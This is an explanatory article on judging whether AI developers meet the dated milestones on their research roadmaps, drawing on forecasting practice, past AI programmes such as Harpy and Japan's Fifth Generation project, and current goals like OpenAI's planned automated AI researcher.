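# Evaluating AI developers' long-term research roadmaps and milestones

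## What is an AI research roadmap, and when is a milestone met?

An AI research roadmap is a public statement by an AI developer of what it intends to build or find out over several years, and in what order. Its milestones are results that people should be able to recognise when the developer reaches them, and they usually have dates. For example, OpenAI has named March 2028 as its date for an automated AI researcher. Developers later announce whether they reached a milestone, and readers' ability to check the announcement depends largely on how the developer worded the milestone.

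The word "roadmap" came into technology planning from manufacturing. Cambridge's Institute for Manufacturing quotes Bob Galvin, who ran Motorola when roadmapping took hold there, as calling a roadmap "an extended look at the future of a chosen field of inquiry", drawn from the collective knowledge of the people driving change in it. Some industries make roadmaps jointly. IEEE's *Roadmaps (technology Planning)* describes these as a consensus among firms on the technical problems of the next ten to fifteen years, usually drawn as a chart with a time axis and arrows showing which steps must precede which. An AI developer's roadmap tends to be less detailed. It gives one company's view, sometimes in a livestream or a blog post, and may include the dates but omit the arrows, which would let outsiders see in the second year that a milestone for the fifth was in trouble.

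### Targets, forecasts and commitments

A target is a result the developer says it is working towards, whether or not it thinks the result is likely. A forecast is a statement of what the speaker expects to happen, with or without a probability. A commitment is a promise about the developer's own conduct, such as publishing a test result or holding back a model until outsiders have examined it. According to the OTexts textbook chapter *Forecasting, planning and goals*, businesses frequently confuse forecasts with goals, and too often set goals without any forecast of whether they are realistic.

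Forecasts, targets and commitments should be judged differently when a developer falls short. Suppose a laboratory sets a target for 2028 and gives itself a 30% chance of meeting it. If it fails, that doesn't discredit the forecast, because failure was the likelier outcome. A miss would count more against a forecast of 90%, but it would still be weak evidence, since about one in ten such forecasts should fail. Forecasts can therefore be graded only over a long record. A missed target should be judged by how close the developer came and whether the aim was sensible, and a commitment by whether the developer did what it promised.

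That last question is about conduct, which is harder to grade than it looks. The American fact-checking outlet PolitiFact tracked 533 of Barack Obama's campaign promises, and explains in *The Obameter* that it rated outcomes and ignored intentions. A promise that Congress blocked counted as broken, because the staff found it impossible to rate how hard a politician had tried. This seems the right rule for deciding whether a promise was kept, but blame is a separate matter, because some pledges fail when other people block them. In *The Fulfillment of Parties’ Election Pledges*, Thomson, Royed and colleagues (2016) followed 18,743 pledges from 54 election campaigns in 12 countries and found that parties governing alone were more likely to keep their pledges than parties in coalitions. A developer that breaks a commitment under a court order has still broken it, but most people would think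 worse of one that quietly dropped its commitment.

Real announcements often blur these categories. In October 2025, OpenAI set dates for a "research intern" and a full AI researcher. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote at the time, "We may totally fail at this goal", which is the language of a target. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'* quotes Altman calling the same dates "plausible", which is a weak forecast, while The Information heard a "very specific prediction".

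### What the milestones are about

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), one of three terms that often appear on AI roadmaps, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Developers define it in different ways, and Parallel Forecast's *Best practices for question writing* uses "AGI" as its example of a term with too many meanings to support a clear forecasting question.

AI research automation is the use of AI to do AI research and engineering. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides that work into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Automation can range from a researcher asking an AI for hypotheses to teams of AI systems carrying out every stage. A developer's claim to have "automated research" is therefore vague unless it specifies which stages are automated and how much of each.

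Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) traces the idea to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good discussed an "ultraintelligent machine". The loop can include people, AI agents, automated tests and data centres, as long as the gains from one round add to the capacity for the next. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) similarly takes "self" to mean only that the process feeds back into itself. More AI involvement in research does not by itself show that such a loop exists.

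Companies disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun, largely because they define it differently. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as AI development "itself accelerated by AI" and reports early signs of it in today's systems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and concludes, "We are not there yet." But Anthropic also says that AI is already speeding up its work, and its Claude model was writing more than 80% of the code it merged as of May 2026, which would count as early signs under OpenAI's definition.

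### Six things to write down in advance

A milestone is checkable if evidence could settle whether it was met, and firm language does little to help. Thomson and colleagues count "we support" as a pledge if the phrase introduces a specific action or outcome, but reject "we will ensure that our government shows respect for families" because nobody could gather evidence that would settle it. Forecasters have a stricter standard. *Question writing and submission guidelines*, published by the online forecasting platform Metaculus, recommends a "clairvoyance test", which it credits to the psychologist Philip Tetlock. A question passes if someone who could see the future could say definitively whether the event had happened. "Will the US decline as a world power?" fails because the clairvoyant would have to ask what "decline" meant. The guidelines suggest replacing it with several narrower questions,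 such as whether the country will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's GDP rankings before 2050.

For an AI milestone to pass, the developer has to state six things:

1. **The ability.** What the system does, described as actions and results, with the borderline cases sorted out beforehand.
2. **The conditions.** How much human help the system gets, and how much computing power, time and money. A system that needs a thousand attempts and an expert to pick the best one has a different ability from a system that gets it right alone.
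3. **The level of success.** How often the system must succeed and how good the result must be. The same system can pass at 50% and fail at 80%.
4. **The date.** The last day that counts. "By 2029" could mean before the year starts or before it ends, and with no date at all a developer can meet a milestone but never miss it.
5. **The judge.** Who decides. Metaculus does not let the author of a question resolve it. A developer that rules on its own milestone is offering a self-assessment, which may be accurate but needs checking.
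6. **The evidence.** What the developer will show, to whom, and what happens if it shows nothing.

Forecasters call such terms resolution criteria. Metaculus compares them to a legal contract and notes that two people can read the same criteria carefully and still interpret them in different but equally reasonable ways.

### One laboratory, two judges

Suppose a developer announces "an AI that can run a laboratory's experiments by 2029", and adds that two outside chemists, Weller and Ito, will decide whether it has succeeded. (This example is invented.) The announcement specifies an ability, a date and judges, but not the conditions the AI must work under, how well it must perform, or what evidence will be used to judge it.

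In November 2028, which meets the deadline on any reading of "by 2029", the developer reports on its system's eight weeks in a chemistry laboratory. The system attempted 200 experiments and got usable results from 130. Technicians loaded samples and cleared jammed instruments throughout. In 40 of the 130 successes, a staff chemist also changed the system's plan partway through. The developer sends Weller and Ito a summary table and twelve worked cases it chose itself.

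Weller decides that the developer has met the milestone. People who run laboratories also have technicians and take advice from colleagues, so Weller counts all 130 successes out of 200. That is 65%, which Weller considers respectable in a field where experiments often fail. Weller also accepts a signed company report as evidence. Ito decides that the developer has missed the milestone. In Ito's view, the system was not running the experiment if a chemist had to rescue the plan, which leaves 90 successes, or 45%. Ito would not keep a laboratory manager with that rate, and does not think twelve hand-picked cases prove even that much. Both judges are fair, but the milestone does not specify how much human help is allowed, what success rate is required, or what evidence is sufficient, so each had to make sensible assumptions about all three.

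A similar problem arose in a real bet from 2016 on whether restaurants would sell a dish made from cultured meat for under $100. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* recounts that near the end of 2021 it was unclear what "regularly sell" or even "restaurant" meant, so an arbiter had to settle it.

Here is the invented milestone again, with nothing left blank:

> By the end of 31 December 2028 (UTC), our system will carry 200 experiments from written request to reported result. The judges will draw the experiments by lot from the waiting list of a chemistry laboratory we do not own. Technicians may load samples and repair instruments, but an experiment counts as a failure if anyone changes the system's plan or interprets its data. Computing may cost no more than $300 per experiment. We succeed if at least 160 results agree with a repeat by hand, within the laboratory's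 usual margin of error. Weller and Ito decide, and a third chemist, whom they choose before the trial, breaks any tie. If they do not have complete logs of all 200 experiments by the deadline, we have missed the milestone.

If the trial had run on these terms with the same results, Weller and Ito would both have counted at most 90 successes, 70 short of the required 160, and judged the milestone missed. The developer could have set the threshold at 80 just as precisely, and both would then have judged the milestone met, provided the repeats by hand held up. People can still disagree about whether the threshold is worth reaching, but they can debate that before the trial.

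Vague wording also makes real commitments hard to score. In 2023 and 2024 the White House secured voluntary commitments from AI companies on safety, security and public trust. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies. Two scorers working separately agreed at first on 363 of the 480 decisions (75.6%), and ambiguous wording was a core source of the disagreements. One indicator was whether a company protects children. Meta got the point for working with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The study's first recommendation is that a commitment should specify the goal and the evidence that would show completion.

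Thomson and colleagues found higher agreement on election pledges. Seven researchers sorted 40 pledges into fully, partially or not fulfilled, and pairs of researchers agreed 93% of the time on average. The two rates are not directly comparable, since the pledge researchers used a different scale and all worked from the same file of evidence. They had also discarded untestable statements before they began, which the scorers of the White House commitments could not do. Discarding them takes judgement too, and when nine researchers picked out the pledges in one Canadian manifesto, their average agreement was only 74%.

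### The possible verdicts

| Verdict | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Met | The promised evidence, from on or before the date, showing the stated ability at the stated level and under the stated conditions |
| Met late | The same evidence from after the date, together with the original date, so that readers can work out the slippage (the delay between the two) |
| Partly met | A record of which parts the developer achieved, or how near it came to the stated level, and what is still lacking |
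| Met only under a changed definition | Both wordings with their dates, and a result that passes the later one but fails the earlier |
| Missed | A trial that fell short, or a deadline that passed under terms that count silence as a miss |
| Untestable | Wording that supports opposite verdicts on the same facts, or facts that nobody can establish |

"Partly met" is the easiest verdict to abuse, because almost any effort achieves part of its goal. PolitiFact's equivalent, "Compromise", requires an outcome that falls substantially short of the promise but still achieves something significant. Summary figures can hide the difference between partial and full success. Thomson and colleagues, for example, report that governing parties fulfilled 59% of their pledges "at least partially", which counts partly and fully kept pledges the same. Comparing two developers' records therefore requires knowing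 how each count treats partly met milestones.

Researchers learn things over three years, so a developer can reasonably revise a milestone if it does so in public and before it has results. A definition published together with the result needs more scrutiny. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), for example, both defines "research intern" and declares the goal met. To check such a claim, an outsider has to find the earlier wording and apply it to the same evidence.

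When a developer publishes nothing, a missed milestone is easy to confuse with an untestable one. Wang and colleagues gave a zero whenever they did not find sufficient public documentation, so a company that kept a commitment privately scored the same as one that ignored it. Scores could also be too high. On the watermarking of AI-generated sound and images, 14 of the 16 companies got full marks, many of them because they made no such models. The average score of 53% therefore measures what companies could show publicly and is only a rough guide to what they did.

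Metaculus marks an unresolvable question "Ambiguous" when nobody can establish what happened, and "Annulled" when the facts are clear but the question's wording doesn't determine how they count. The distinction is useful for AI milestones because a developer can fix the first problem later by releasing its records. The original argument between Weller and Ito was an example of the second problem, because no amount of data would have settled what it means to run an experiment.

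Even clear verdicts on whether milestones were met have to be read alongside how hard the milestones were. Thomson and colleagues tracked 755 pledges by governing parties to leave something as it was, and the parties kept 89% of them at least partially. For pledges to change something, the figure works out at about 56%. A developer can similarly raise its score by announcing milestones it has nearly reached.

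## How did earlier AI programmes do against their own goals?

AI researchers have set themselves dated goals since the 1950s, and many of the dates passed long ago. The four programmes below range from a speech with four predictions to a national project that cost ¥54 billion. One of them met a detailed numerical specification on time, but people still disagreed about whether it had succeeded.

### Simon and Newell's ten-year predictions

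In November 1957 Herbert Simon, an economist who helped to found the field of AI, told a meeting of American operations researchers what computers would do within ten years. Simon and the talk's co-author, Allen Newell, had recently helped to write the Logic Theorist, a program that searched for proofs in symbolic logic. Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, quotes the four predictions, which were roughly these:

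1. A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules keep it out.
2. A computer will "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem".
3. A computer will write music that critics accept "as possessing considerable aesthetic value".
4. Most psychological theories will be computer programs, or "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs".

Herbert Simon's AI predictions had a ten-year deadline, but no one was assigned to judge them, and he ended up doing so himself. When Stewart (1994), in *Herbert A. Simon*, asked him about AI researchers' rosy predictions, Simon answered that all of his except the one about chess had come true within the ten years.

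The chess prediction has the clearest fulfilment date. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov over six games in 1997, thirty years later than predicted, as Conversable Economist's *1957* (2020) recounts. Sullivan (1997), in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, noted that no major chess organisation had recognised the match as a world championship, but also that Kasparov was widely regarded as the best human player, so the objection seems minor. Simon had told Stewart in 1994 that the prediction was off "by a factor of four", which was right to the year. He said he had expected a huge increase in work on computer chess that never came. If so, the forecast depended on a condition that the 1957 wording left out.

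People who knew chess were sceptical from the start. The chess master Hans Berliner recalls on Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* page that he laughed at the prediction. Dreyfus, a philosopher, checked on progress two years before the deadline and found that Newell and Simon's own chess program had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960. He complained that they published nothing about the program's difficulties afterwards, and that Simon then announced a new program that found "highly creative" endings, with little emphasis on the fact that it handled only endings built on continuous checks. Seymour Papert of MIT disputed such charges in a long rebuttal, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. Dreyfus was right about the deadline, but he also wrote in 1965 that no program could play even amateur chess. Soon afterwards he lost to a program at MIT, as Simon told Stewart.

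Simon named no example of the predicted theorem in the interview. One candidate in the 1960s was a geometry program's proof that two angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, which a leading authority had praised as new. Dreyfus traced the proof back to Pappus, in about AD 300. Sullivan suggests a much better candidate, the Robbins problem, an algebra question open since the 1930s that software at Argonne National Laboratory solved in 1996. That proof came 29 years late, and the program did not discover the theorem, since Herbert Robbins had posed the question.

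To test his music prediction, Simon played several professional musicians recordings of two computer-composed pieces from the University of Illinois, without telling them what they were hearing. They found the music aesthetically interesting. "I didn't say it had to be great music," he told Stewart. But he had said that critics would find considerable aesthetic value in it, which is a higher standard with different judges. In the 1957 talk, extracts of which appear in Conversable Economist, Simon mentioned that the Illinois computer was already composing and that "a competent judge" found the result aesthetically interesting. By the standard he used in 1994, the prediction was close to true before he made it. Others credit David Cope's composing programs with fulfilling the prediction, which would put the date near the end of the century.

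The psychology prediction did badly by its deadline. In *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, Gigerenzer and Goldstein examined how psychologists adopted the idea that thinking is computation. Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, which should have been among the first to adopt it, was still running no simulations of thought in 1969. In 1965–1966 its computer was in use for an average of 83 hours a week, 56 of which went to debugging and maintenance. Psychologists accepted the idea only after personal computers reached their laboratories in the late 1970s. Simon read this account and found its explanation of the delay convincing, which is hard to reconcile with his comment to Stewart that one could at most "quibble about the word *most*".

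A strict scorer would probably have marked all four predictions as missed in 1967. Simon conceded only chess. In an email exchange (Rapaport and Simon 1998, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*), he called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again. He could count the other three as successes because they contained words such as "important", "considerable" and "most", and he decided afterwards what those words required.

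Some readers objected to the talk's language at the time. The mathematician Richard Bellman called it irresponsible to say that machines "think", "learn" and "create" without defining the terms, and Simon and Newell replied that they meant exactly what the words mean for people. *On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell*, a letter in the journal that published the talk, advised would-be prophets to "Never make negative predictions." There is some sense in this, because one success refutes a forecast that machines will never do something, while someone whose positive forecast fails can always say it was early.

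### The speech programme that met its numbers

Newell also took part in a much more careful attempt to set a goal. By the end of the 1960s, some potential funders had a low opinion of speech recognition. John Pierce of Bell Laboratories compared its attraction to that of "schemes for turning water into gasoline", according to KubeDojo's online history *The DARPA SUR Program*. Before the US defence research agency, ARPA (later DARPA), paid for five years of Speech Understanding Research, it asked a study group under Newell to say what the work should achieve.

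The group's first specification was for a system that could understand a 10,000-word vocabulary over the telephone by 1973. In May 1971 the group concluded that three years was not enough, and it wrote an easier specification for 1976, which it gave a "moderate chance of success". The programme therefore had a target and a rough forecast of meeting it, and the group had revised the target publicly before anyone had results.

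The specification measured mistakes by semantic error, the share of sentences that the system misunderstood badly enough to do the wrong thing. Mishearing "the" as "a" would not matter if the system still fetched the right document. Four systems attempted the specification, and the only one to meet it was Harpy, built at Carnegie Mellon University by Bruce Lowerre and Raj Reddy. The table combines figures from KubeDojo and from Reddy's *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*.

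| | Specification, 1971 | Harpy, 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | Continuous | Continuous |
| Speakers | Many, cooperative, with a General American accent | Five (three men, two women) |
| Setting | Quiet room, good microphone | Computer terminal room, close-talking microphone |
| Tuning to each speaker | Slight | 20 to 30 sentences |
| Vocabulary | About 1,000 words | 1,011 words |
| Grammar | Highly artificial | Restricted |
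| Task | For example, data management | Document retrieval |
| Semantic error | Under 10% | 5% |
| Speed | A few times real time, on a machine running 100 million instructions a second | 80 times real time, on a machine running 0.35 million |
| Date | 1976 | Working in August, demonstrated in September |

Harpy was a real achievement in programming, although it ran slowly at the demonstration. It took 80 times real time, or four minutes for a three-second sentence. But it needed only about 28 million instructions for each second of speech, while the specification allowed several hundred million. It should have kept up with the speaker on the computer that the study group had assumed.

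Reddy called the programme one of the few cases in AI of a five-year prediction "realized on time and within budget". He gave much of the credit to a series of throwaway systems. Hearsay-I, demonstrated in 1972, got 69% of sentences wrong on average across a range of tasks. Dragon, in 1974, got 51% wrong and was five to ten times slower. Neither came near the final goal, but the researchers learned from them which ideas worked and combined the best ones in Harpy.

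Much of the argument about Harpy's success also comes from its method. The researchers first compiled every sentence the grammar allowed, with its possible pronunciations, into a single network. When someone spoke, the program moved through the network from left to right, comparing the sounds with each possible path. At each step it kept the best path and a few that matched nearly as well and dropped the rest, so it never had to go back. This was fast and accurate, but it worked only for sentences in the network, so it failed when someone phrased a request in a way the grammar didn't include.

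Vocabulary size is therefore a poor measure of how hard Harpy's task was. If a grammar allows only ten words to follow any given word, the system chooses among ten candidates at each step, even if its dictionary contains a thousand. IBM researchers, whose speech work ARPA did not fund, wrote in a 1983 paper quoted by KubeDojo that vocabulary size by itself was "practically useless as a measure of difficulty". They proposed measuring perplexity instead, which reflects how many plausible next words remain at each point. The 1971 specification gave a number for vocabulary but described the grammar only as "highly artificial", so a developer could satisfy it with a very restrictive grammar.

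The other systems show how much this mattered. Hearsay-II, also from Carnegie Mellon, made 16% semantic errors with Harpy's grammar and 26% with a more complex one, even though the researchers tested it on about 100 sentences from its own training data. Reddy's introduction nonetheless describes its accuracy as similar to Harpy's. HWIM, built by the contractor BBN, attempted a fairly general subset of English, with sentences such as "What is the round-trip fare to Chicago?" and many more possible continuations at each step. It understood about half of its test sentences, which came from three speakers. Harpy met the specification and HWIM did not, but HWIM's test was much harder, so someone who wanted a machine to understand ordinary requests might reasonably have been more interested in HWIM.

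"Many speakers" and "slight" tuning were also open to argument. Five speakers is not many, and KubeDojo reports that later accounts differed over whether 20 to 30 sentences per person was slight or substantial tuning. Reddy's own results suggest that new speakers would have made recognition harder. On strings of spoken digits, Harpy got 2% of words wrong when tuned to the speaker. With one set of sound patterns for everybody, the error rate rose to 7% across twenty people, ten of them new to the system, and telephone speech raised it to as much as 11%. The abandoned 1973 specification had asked for telephone speech with a vocabulary of 10,000 words.

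Most of the judges were insiders. Reddy had sat on the study group that wrote the specification, and so had Dennis Klatt, whose 1977 review became the standard account of the programme. The steering committee's summary, *Speech understanding systems* (1977), concluded that the work had shown that computers could be programmed to understand connected speech. It reports that Harpy got 91% of sentences right. This is consistent with a semantic error of 5%, because some misheard sentences still led to the right action. Insiders could have been generous in judging five speakers to be "many", but they had much less room for generosity with the error rate. They also published the conditions along with the score.

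"Met" therefore seems the right verdict. The study group had announced the artificial grammar, quiet room and cooperative speakers five years earlier, so Carnegie Mellon did not add them to rescue a weak result. The critics' objection to the specification itself is stronger. Pierce had argued that speech recognisers would remain very limited until they understood language almost as well as a native speaker, and a system could pass the 1976 test without making much progress towards that level of understanding.

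The programme looked more successful as a technical project than as a way to secure further research, because ARPA did not immediately continue the same line of work. The programme's approach to testing lasted longer. The study group had asked for shared public data so that outsiders could compare systems and see why they failed, and DARPA organised the work around shared evaluations when it returned to funding speech research in the mid-1980s.

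### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1982, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the Fifth Generation Computer Project, which was much larger and had much less exact goals. The name referred to a new generation of computers that would work by drawing conclusions from stored knowledge. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the project's cost over ten years at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and its staff at around 100 young engineers.

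Ehud Shapiro, a computer scientist, recorded the project's aims in its first year. Shapiro (1992), in *Report*, quotes the "ultimate goal" as developing hardware and software "suitable for the major computer applications of the next decade", which the Japanese planners expected to be "Knowledge Information Processing". The project was also meant to raise Japan's prestige and refute the accusation that the country only exploited other people's research. According to San José State University's account, the planners also hoped for operating systems that could work out what a user wanted. To test these aims in 1992, an outsider would first have had to decide what "suitable" meant and which applications counted as major.

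The work itself was narrower. The researchers committed to logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the computer derives what follows from them, and to parallel machines, which do many such steps at once. KubeDojo's *The Japanese Threat* lists small and medium-sized subsystems in 1985–1988 and a prototype system in the final stage, which the project extended to four years. The main results were parallel computers for logical inference and the software to run on them. In a two-year follow-on project from April 1993, the researchers adapted their programming language to run on ordinary Unix machines. This made the software useful to more people, but it also removed the need for the special hardware.

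Judges' verdicts on the FGCS project in June 1992 depended heavily on which version of the project they had in mind. In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, Bibel (1992) considered several ways of judging it. He wrote that the project would count as a "total failure" by economic impact, which so far was probably close to zero, but he thought this was the wrong test for basic research. He also argued that the public had mistaken a vision of knowledge engineering for the project's final targets. As a scientist, he praised the project for showing that logic could serve as a single framework for designing both machines and software, and for its large gains from parallelism.

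Bibel had a point about basic research, which often pays off late. But the project's director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, seems to have accepted that people were holding it to its goals. In a New York Times story that San José State University reproduces, Fuchi said critics had called the project reckless ten years earlier and now criticised it "because we have failed to achieve such grand goals". The newspaper described the project as "fizzling to a close".

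There were also reasons to be wary of the praise. Two ministry officials attended the project's evaluation workshop, and Shapiro, who had come to give an assessment, compared the event to "well-orchestrated psychological warfare" against them. Members of what he called the "Logic Programming Mafia" stood up one after another to praise the project and urge the officials to extend the life of its research institute, though Shapiro did not think they had coordinated their speeches. They may well have believed what they said, but many of them worked in a field that the project had made more important, and the goals were broad enough for them to choose what to praise. The project's technical results were real, but its broad aims were untestable by the six requirements for a checkable milestone.

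### Strategic Computing's autonomous vehicle

In 1983 DARPA launched its own large computing programme, Strategic Computing. Its managers disagreed about how specific their goals should be. Robert Kahn, who ran the agency's computing office, wanted to build up the underlying technology and thought it largely futile to name applications in advance, because nobody could predict how the research would turn out. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, also knew that the research was uncertain, but he was willing to promise applications to get the money. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, which draws on Alex Roland and Philip Shiman's history of the programme, credits this willingness with winning support for the programme in Washington. The three applications in the title became the programme's showpieces.

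The land vehicle was supposed to drive itself, and its plan set yearly goals for speed and terrain. These goals let a sponsor see trouble earlier than a single distant deadline would, but yearly demonstrations can also distort research. A contractor who has to show a moving vehicle next spring has good reason to tune it to the test road, and less reason to try a better method that won't work for another three years. Carnegie Mellon's speech researchers had much more freedom because the test that counted came at the end. They could build Hearsay-I and Dragon, learn from them and throw them away.

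The ability the vehicle was meant to demonstrate took decades longer to develop. DARPA (2004) reported that prototype autonomous vehicles still often moved very slowly, while military missions needed an average of at least 15 to 20 miles an hour over some relevant distance. The agency set up its Grand Challenge, a competition for driverless vehicles, to speed up progress. More recently, DARPA has described vehicles from its RACER programme, begun in 2021, crossing complex terrain without human intervention. Cooper's critics could fairly say that the promised application was far from ready in the 1980s. His defenders could reply that the programme might not have existed without a named application, and that much of the money went into computing research with other uses.

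Harpy's score met the specification, but this did not show that a computer could understand ordinary speech. The goals set by Simon and the Fifth Generation project were defined so loosely that supporters and critics could reach opposite verdicts on the same results.

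## What are today's developers aiming for, and why do they name dates?

Most large AI developers say they are working towards general intelligence or something more powerful, but few say when they intend to get there. OpenAI is the main exception. It announced more than two years ahead that it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The company set no deadlines for its earliest goals, which are now old enough to judge.

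### OpenAI's four goals from 2016

In June 2016, six months after its founding, OpenAI published a list of technical goals. It wanted to measure its progress, build a household robot, build an agent that understood language, and train one agent to play many games. OpenAI (2016) warned that "the details may change".

OpenAI wanted the measure to be a "living metric" of how well an AI agent could do what its user intended in many settings. It planned to build the measure from games, robotics tasks and language tasks that all used the same controls, so that a single agent could attempt everything. In December 2016 the company released Universe, which let an agent operate more than a thousand games, websites and other programs by looking at the screen and using a virtual keyboard and mouse. That was close to the plan, but OpenAI later dropped Universe in favour of a library of old video games,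 and neither became its regular measure of progress. OpenAI therefore seems to have only partly met the goal.

In 2016 OpenAI announced a project to have an ordinary commercial robot learn basic housework. The company's best-known robotics work used a single robotic hand, which researchers showed solving a Rubik's Cube in October 2019. The hand succeeded in 20% of attempts from the hardest starting positions and 60% from easier ones. By 2021 OpenAI had closed the robotics team, and Wojciech Zaremba, the co-founder who had led it, blamed a shortage of training data. The 2016 project ended without a robot that could do housework, though OpenAI later took up robotics again.

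OpenAI did much better with language. It wanted an agent that could carry out a complex task described in words and ask for clarification if the task was ambiguous. In 2016 it knew of no promising algorithms for holding a conversation, fully understanding a document or following complex instructions. ChatGPT could do a fair amount of all three when OpenAI released it in November 2022, although OpenAI admitted at launch that the model usually guessed what an ambiguous question meant. By 2025 the company's "deep research" tool was asking users follow-up questions before starting a long report. OpenAI therefore met this goal between six and nine years after setting it.

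OpenAI's games goal was to build one agent able to solve any game in the initial metric. Its most famous game-playing agents each specialised in one game. OpenAI lists an agent that scored 74,500 on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after a single human demonstration, and another of its systems beat the world champions at Dota 2 in 2019. Google DeepMind came closer to the goal in 2022 with Gato, a single network that could play many Atari games, caption images and control a robot arm. By then, no agent had mastered the collection of games that OpenAI's goal referred to, and OpenAI had abandoned the collection.

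So OpenAI clearly met one of the four goals, and that one became the basis of its business. In its 2016 list, OpenAI gave little indication of which goal this would be and did not anticipate how it would succeed. The company expected to need new learning methods, but the most important one, a network design called the transformer, came from researchers at Google in 2017.

### A date for the automated researcher

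OpenAI's next prominent research goals were much narrower and had dates. In a livestream on 28 October 2025, Sam Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said OpenAI aimed to have an AI research intern by September 2026 and an AI researcher by March 2028. The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* calls this the company's first official timeline for AI research. Altman described the two goals as the "core thrust of our research program", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*.

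In a written summary, Altman called them internal goals and said the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. He thought the public had an interest in knowing about the goals, given how large the effects could be. The announcement gave two dates and the amount of hardware, but it did not specify a success rate, who would judge the results, or what evidence OpenAI would publish.

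Altman also explained why the company had not named a date for AGI. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* quotes him as wanting to build a true automated researcher "rather than satisfy everyone with a definition for AGI". This is sensible because research involves tasks, costs and results that people can examine, while arguments about general intelligence tend to become arguments about what the term means. But he also described defining the researcher as part of the goal, so some of the difficulty with definitions remained.

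In June 2026 the company placed the researcher in a broader plan. Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, list three main goals:

- build an automated AI researcher
- accelerate the economy, while making sure that people share widely in the gains
- give everyone on Earth a "personal AGI"

Only the researcher has a date. The plan also says that AI systems doing AI research will determine the pace of progress within the next few years, which helps explain why the company put the researcher at the top.

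### What the other developers have said

Anthropic has published dates, but as forecasts. In its March 2025 recommendations to the White House, it expected "powerful AI" to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027, with properties including intellectual ability that matched or exceeded a Nobel Prize winner's across most disciplines. On a more recent page, Anthropic expects systems smarter than Nobel winners "in many fields" within the next few years. The newer forecast covers fewer fields and is much harder to prove wrong.

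Anthropic describes the automation of AI research as a series of stages. Chatbots helped its staff in 2023–2025, coding agents followed, and today's agents can delegate hours of work to other agents. The next stage, which Anthropic dates "20XX?", is "closing the loop", when AI systems build and train their own successors. Anthropic also says that AI could manage tasks lasting weeks in 2027 if the length of task it can complete keeps doubling every four months. At that rate, the 12-hour tasks of early 2026 would become 96-hour tasks a year later, or more than two working weeks. Anthropic doesn't describe full self-improvement as something it is trying to reach by a deadline, and says it would like the world to have the option of slowing down first.

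Google DeepMind's public statements are vaguer still. When Demis Hassabis stepped aside as its chief executive in August 2026, his colleague Koray Kavukcuoglu promised to deliver on an "ambitious Gemini roadmap as we progress toward AGI" but gave no date (Axios, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, 2026). Hassabis expects AGI by 2030 (Fast Company Middle East, *Demis Hassabis isn’t shying away from AI’s biggest questions*), but his personal expectation doesn't commit the company. He has also talked to Fortune about a "universal assistant" that would follow people across their devices.

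Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in July 2025 that superintelligence was in sight and that Meta wanted everyone to have a personal version, but he didn't say when. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, has described its aim as understanding the universe, which would be hard to date or test. Musk has been more exact about hardware. In July 2025 he said that xAI aimed to have computing power equal to 50 million Nvidia H100 chips within five years.

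Alibaba, the Chinese technology company that makes the Qwen models, has the most explicit sequence of stages. In a September 2025 speech, transcribed in Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO*, chief executive Eddie Wu described three stages on the path to artificial superintelligence, or AI that surpasses human intelligence. AI first learns from people, then acts on their behalf, and finally improves itself and surpasses them. Wu said AI is now in the second stage and gave no date for the third, which zhangxinyue (2025) described as far in the future.

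Here are the main goals together, with the dates that developers have attached to them.

| Developer | Goal | Date | How precise it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Exact month, but several descriptions of the ability and no stated success rate |
| OpenAI | A personal AGI for everyone on Earth | None | Says who should have it, but not what it must do |
| Anthropic | "Powerful AI" at the level of Nobel Prize winners | Late 2026 or early 2027, later "the next few years" | Lists abilities; a forecast and not a target |
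| Anthropic | AI that builds its own successor | "20XX?" | A clear description of the stage, which Anthropic does not present as a target |
| Google DeepMind | Progress towards AGI through the Gemini models | None | Names no ability |
| Meta | Personal superintelligence for everyone | None | Names no test |
| xAI | Understanding the universe | None | Names no test |
| xAI | Computing power equal to 50 million H100 chips | Mid-2030 | A number and a deadline |
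| Alibaba | Self-improving AI that surpasses people | None | Ordered stages, with no threshold between them |
| Alibaba | More than 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity | 2032 | A number and a year |

Developers tend to be much more precise about data centres than about what AI will be able to do. This is partly because buildings are easier to plan than discoveries. Developers also have to order chips and electricity years in advance, which means telling suppliers how much they will need.

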